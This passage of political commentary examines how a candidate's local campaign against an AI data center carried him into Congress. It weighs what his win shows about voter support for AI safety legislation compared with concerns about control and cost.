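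His wider argument does cover AI itself. In *The Progressive-Conservative Approach to AI Data Centers*, an issue of his campaign newsletter, he recounts how Saline Township refused to rezone land for a data center, then gave in when the developers sued, because it could not afford to fight the case. He then describes AI as a very powerful technology that could reshape work, education and war, and that is in the hands of people with dubious morals. He writes that embracing it without slowing down first would be reckless, and he calls this view essentially conservative.

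This is good evidence for Sherman's side roads. Lawrence began with a local grievance voters already had and connected it to the speed of AI development, without having to persuade them about superintelligence. He will also enter Congress with a reason to support safety legislation, and that reason does not depend on money from an AI company.

His victory is much weaker evidence that voters wanted a pause on AI. He also ran on war and the cost of living, and Democrats won seats across the country. Many of his supporters may have wanted only to keep a data center out of their town. His arguments are mostly about who controls AI and who pays for it, which is the difference that worries Leicht. If Congress offered a law that made data centers pay their costs and respect local votes, Lawrence could tell his district he had kept his main promise, even if the law did nothing about how companies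 train their models. A safety group that wants him to vote for more than that will need to ask while the rules are still being written.
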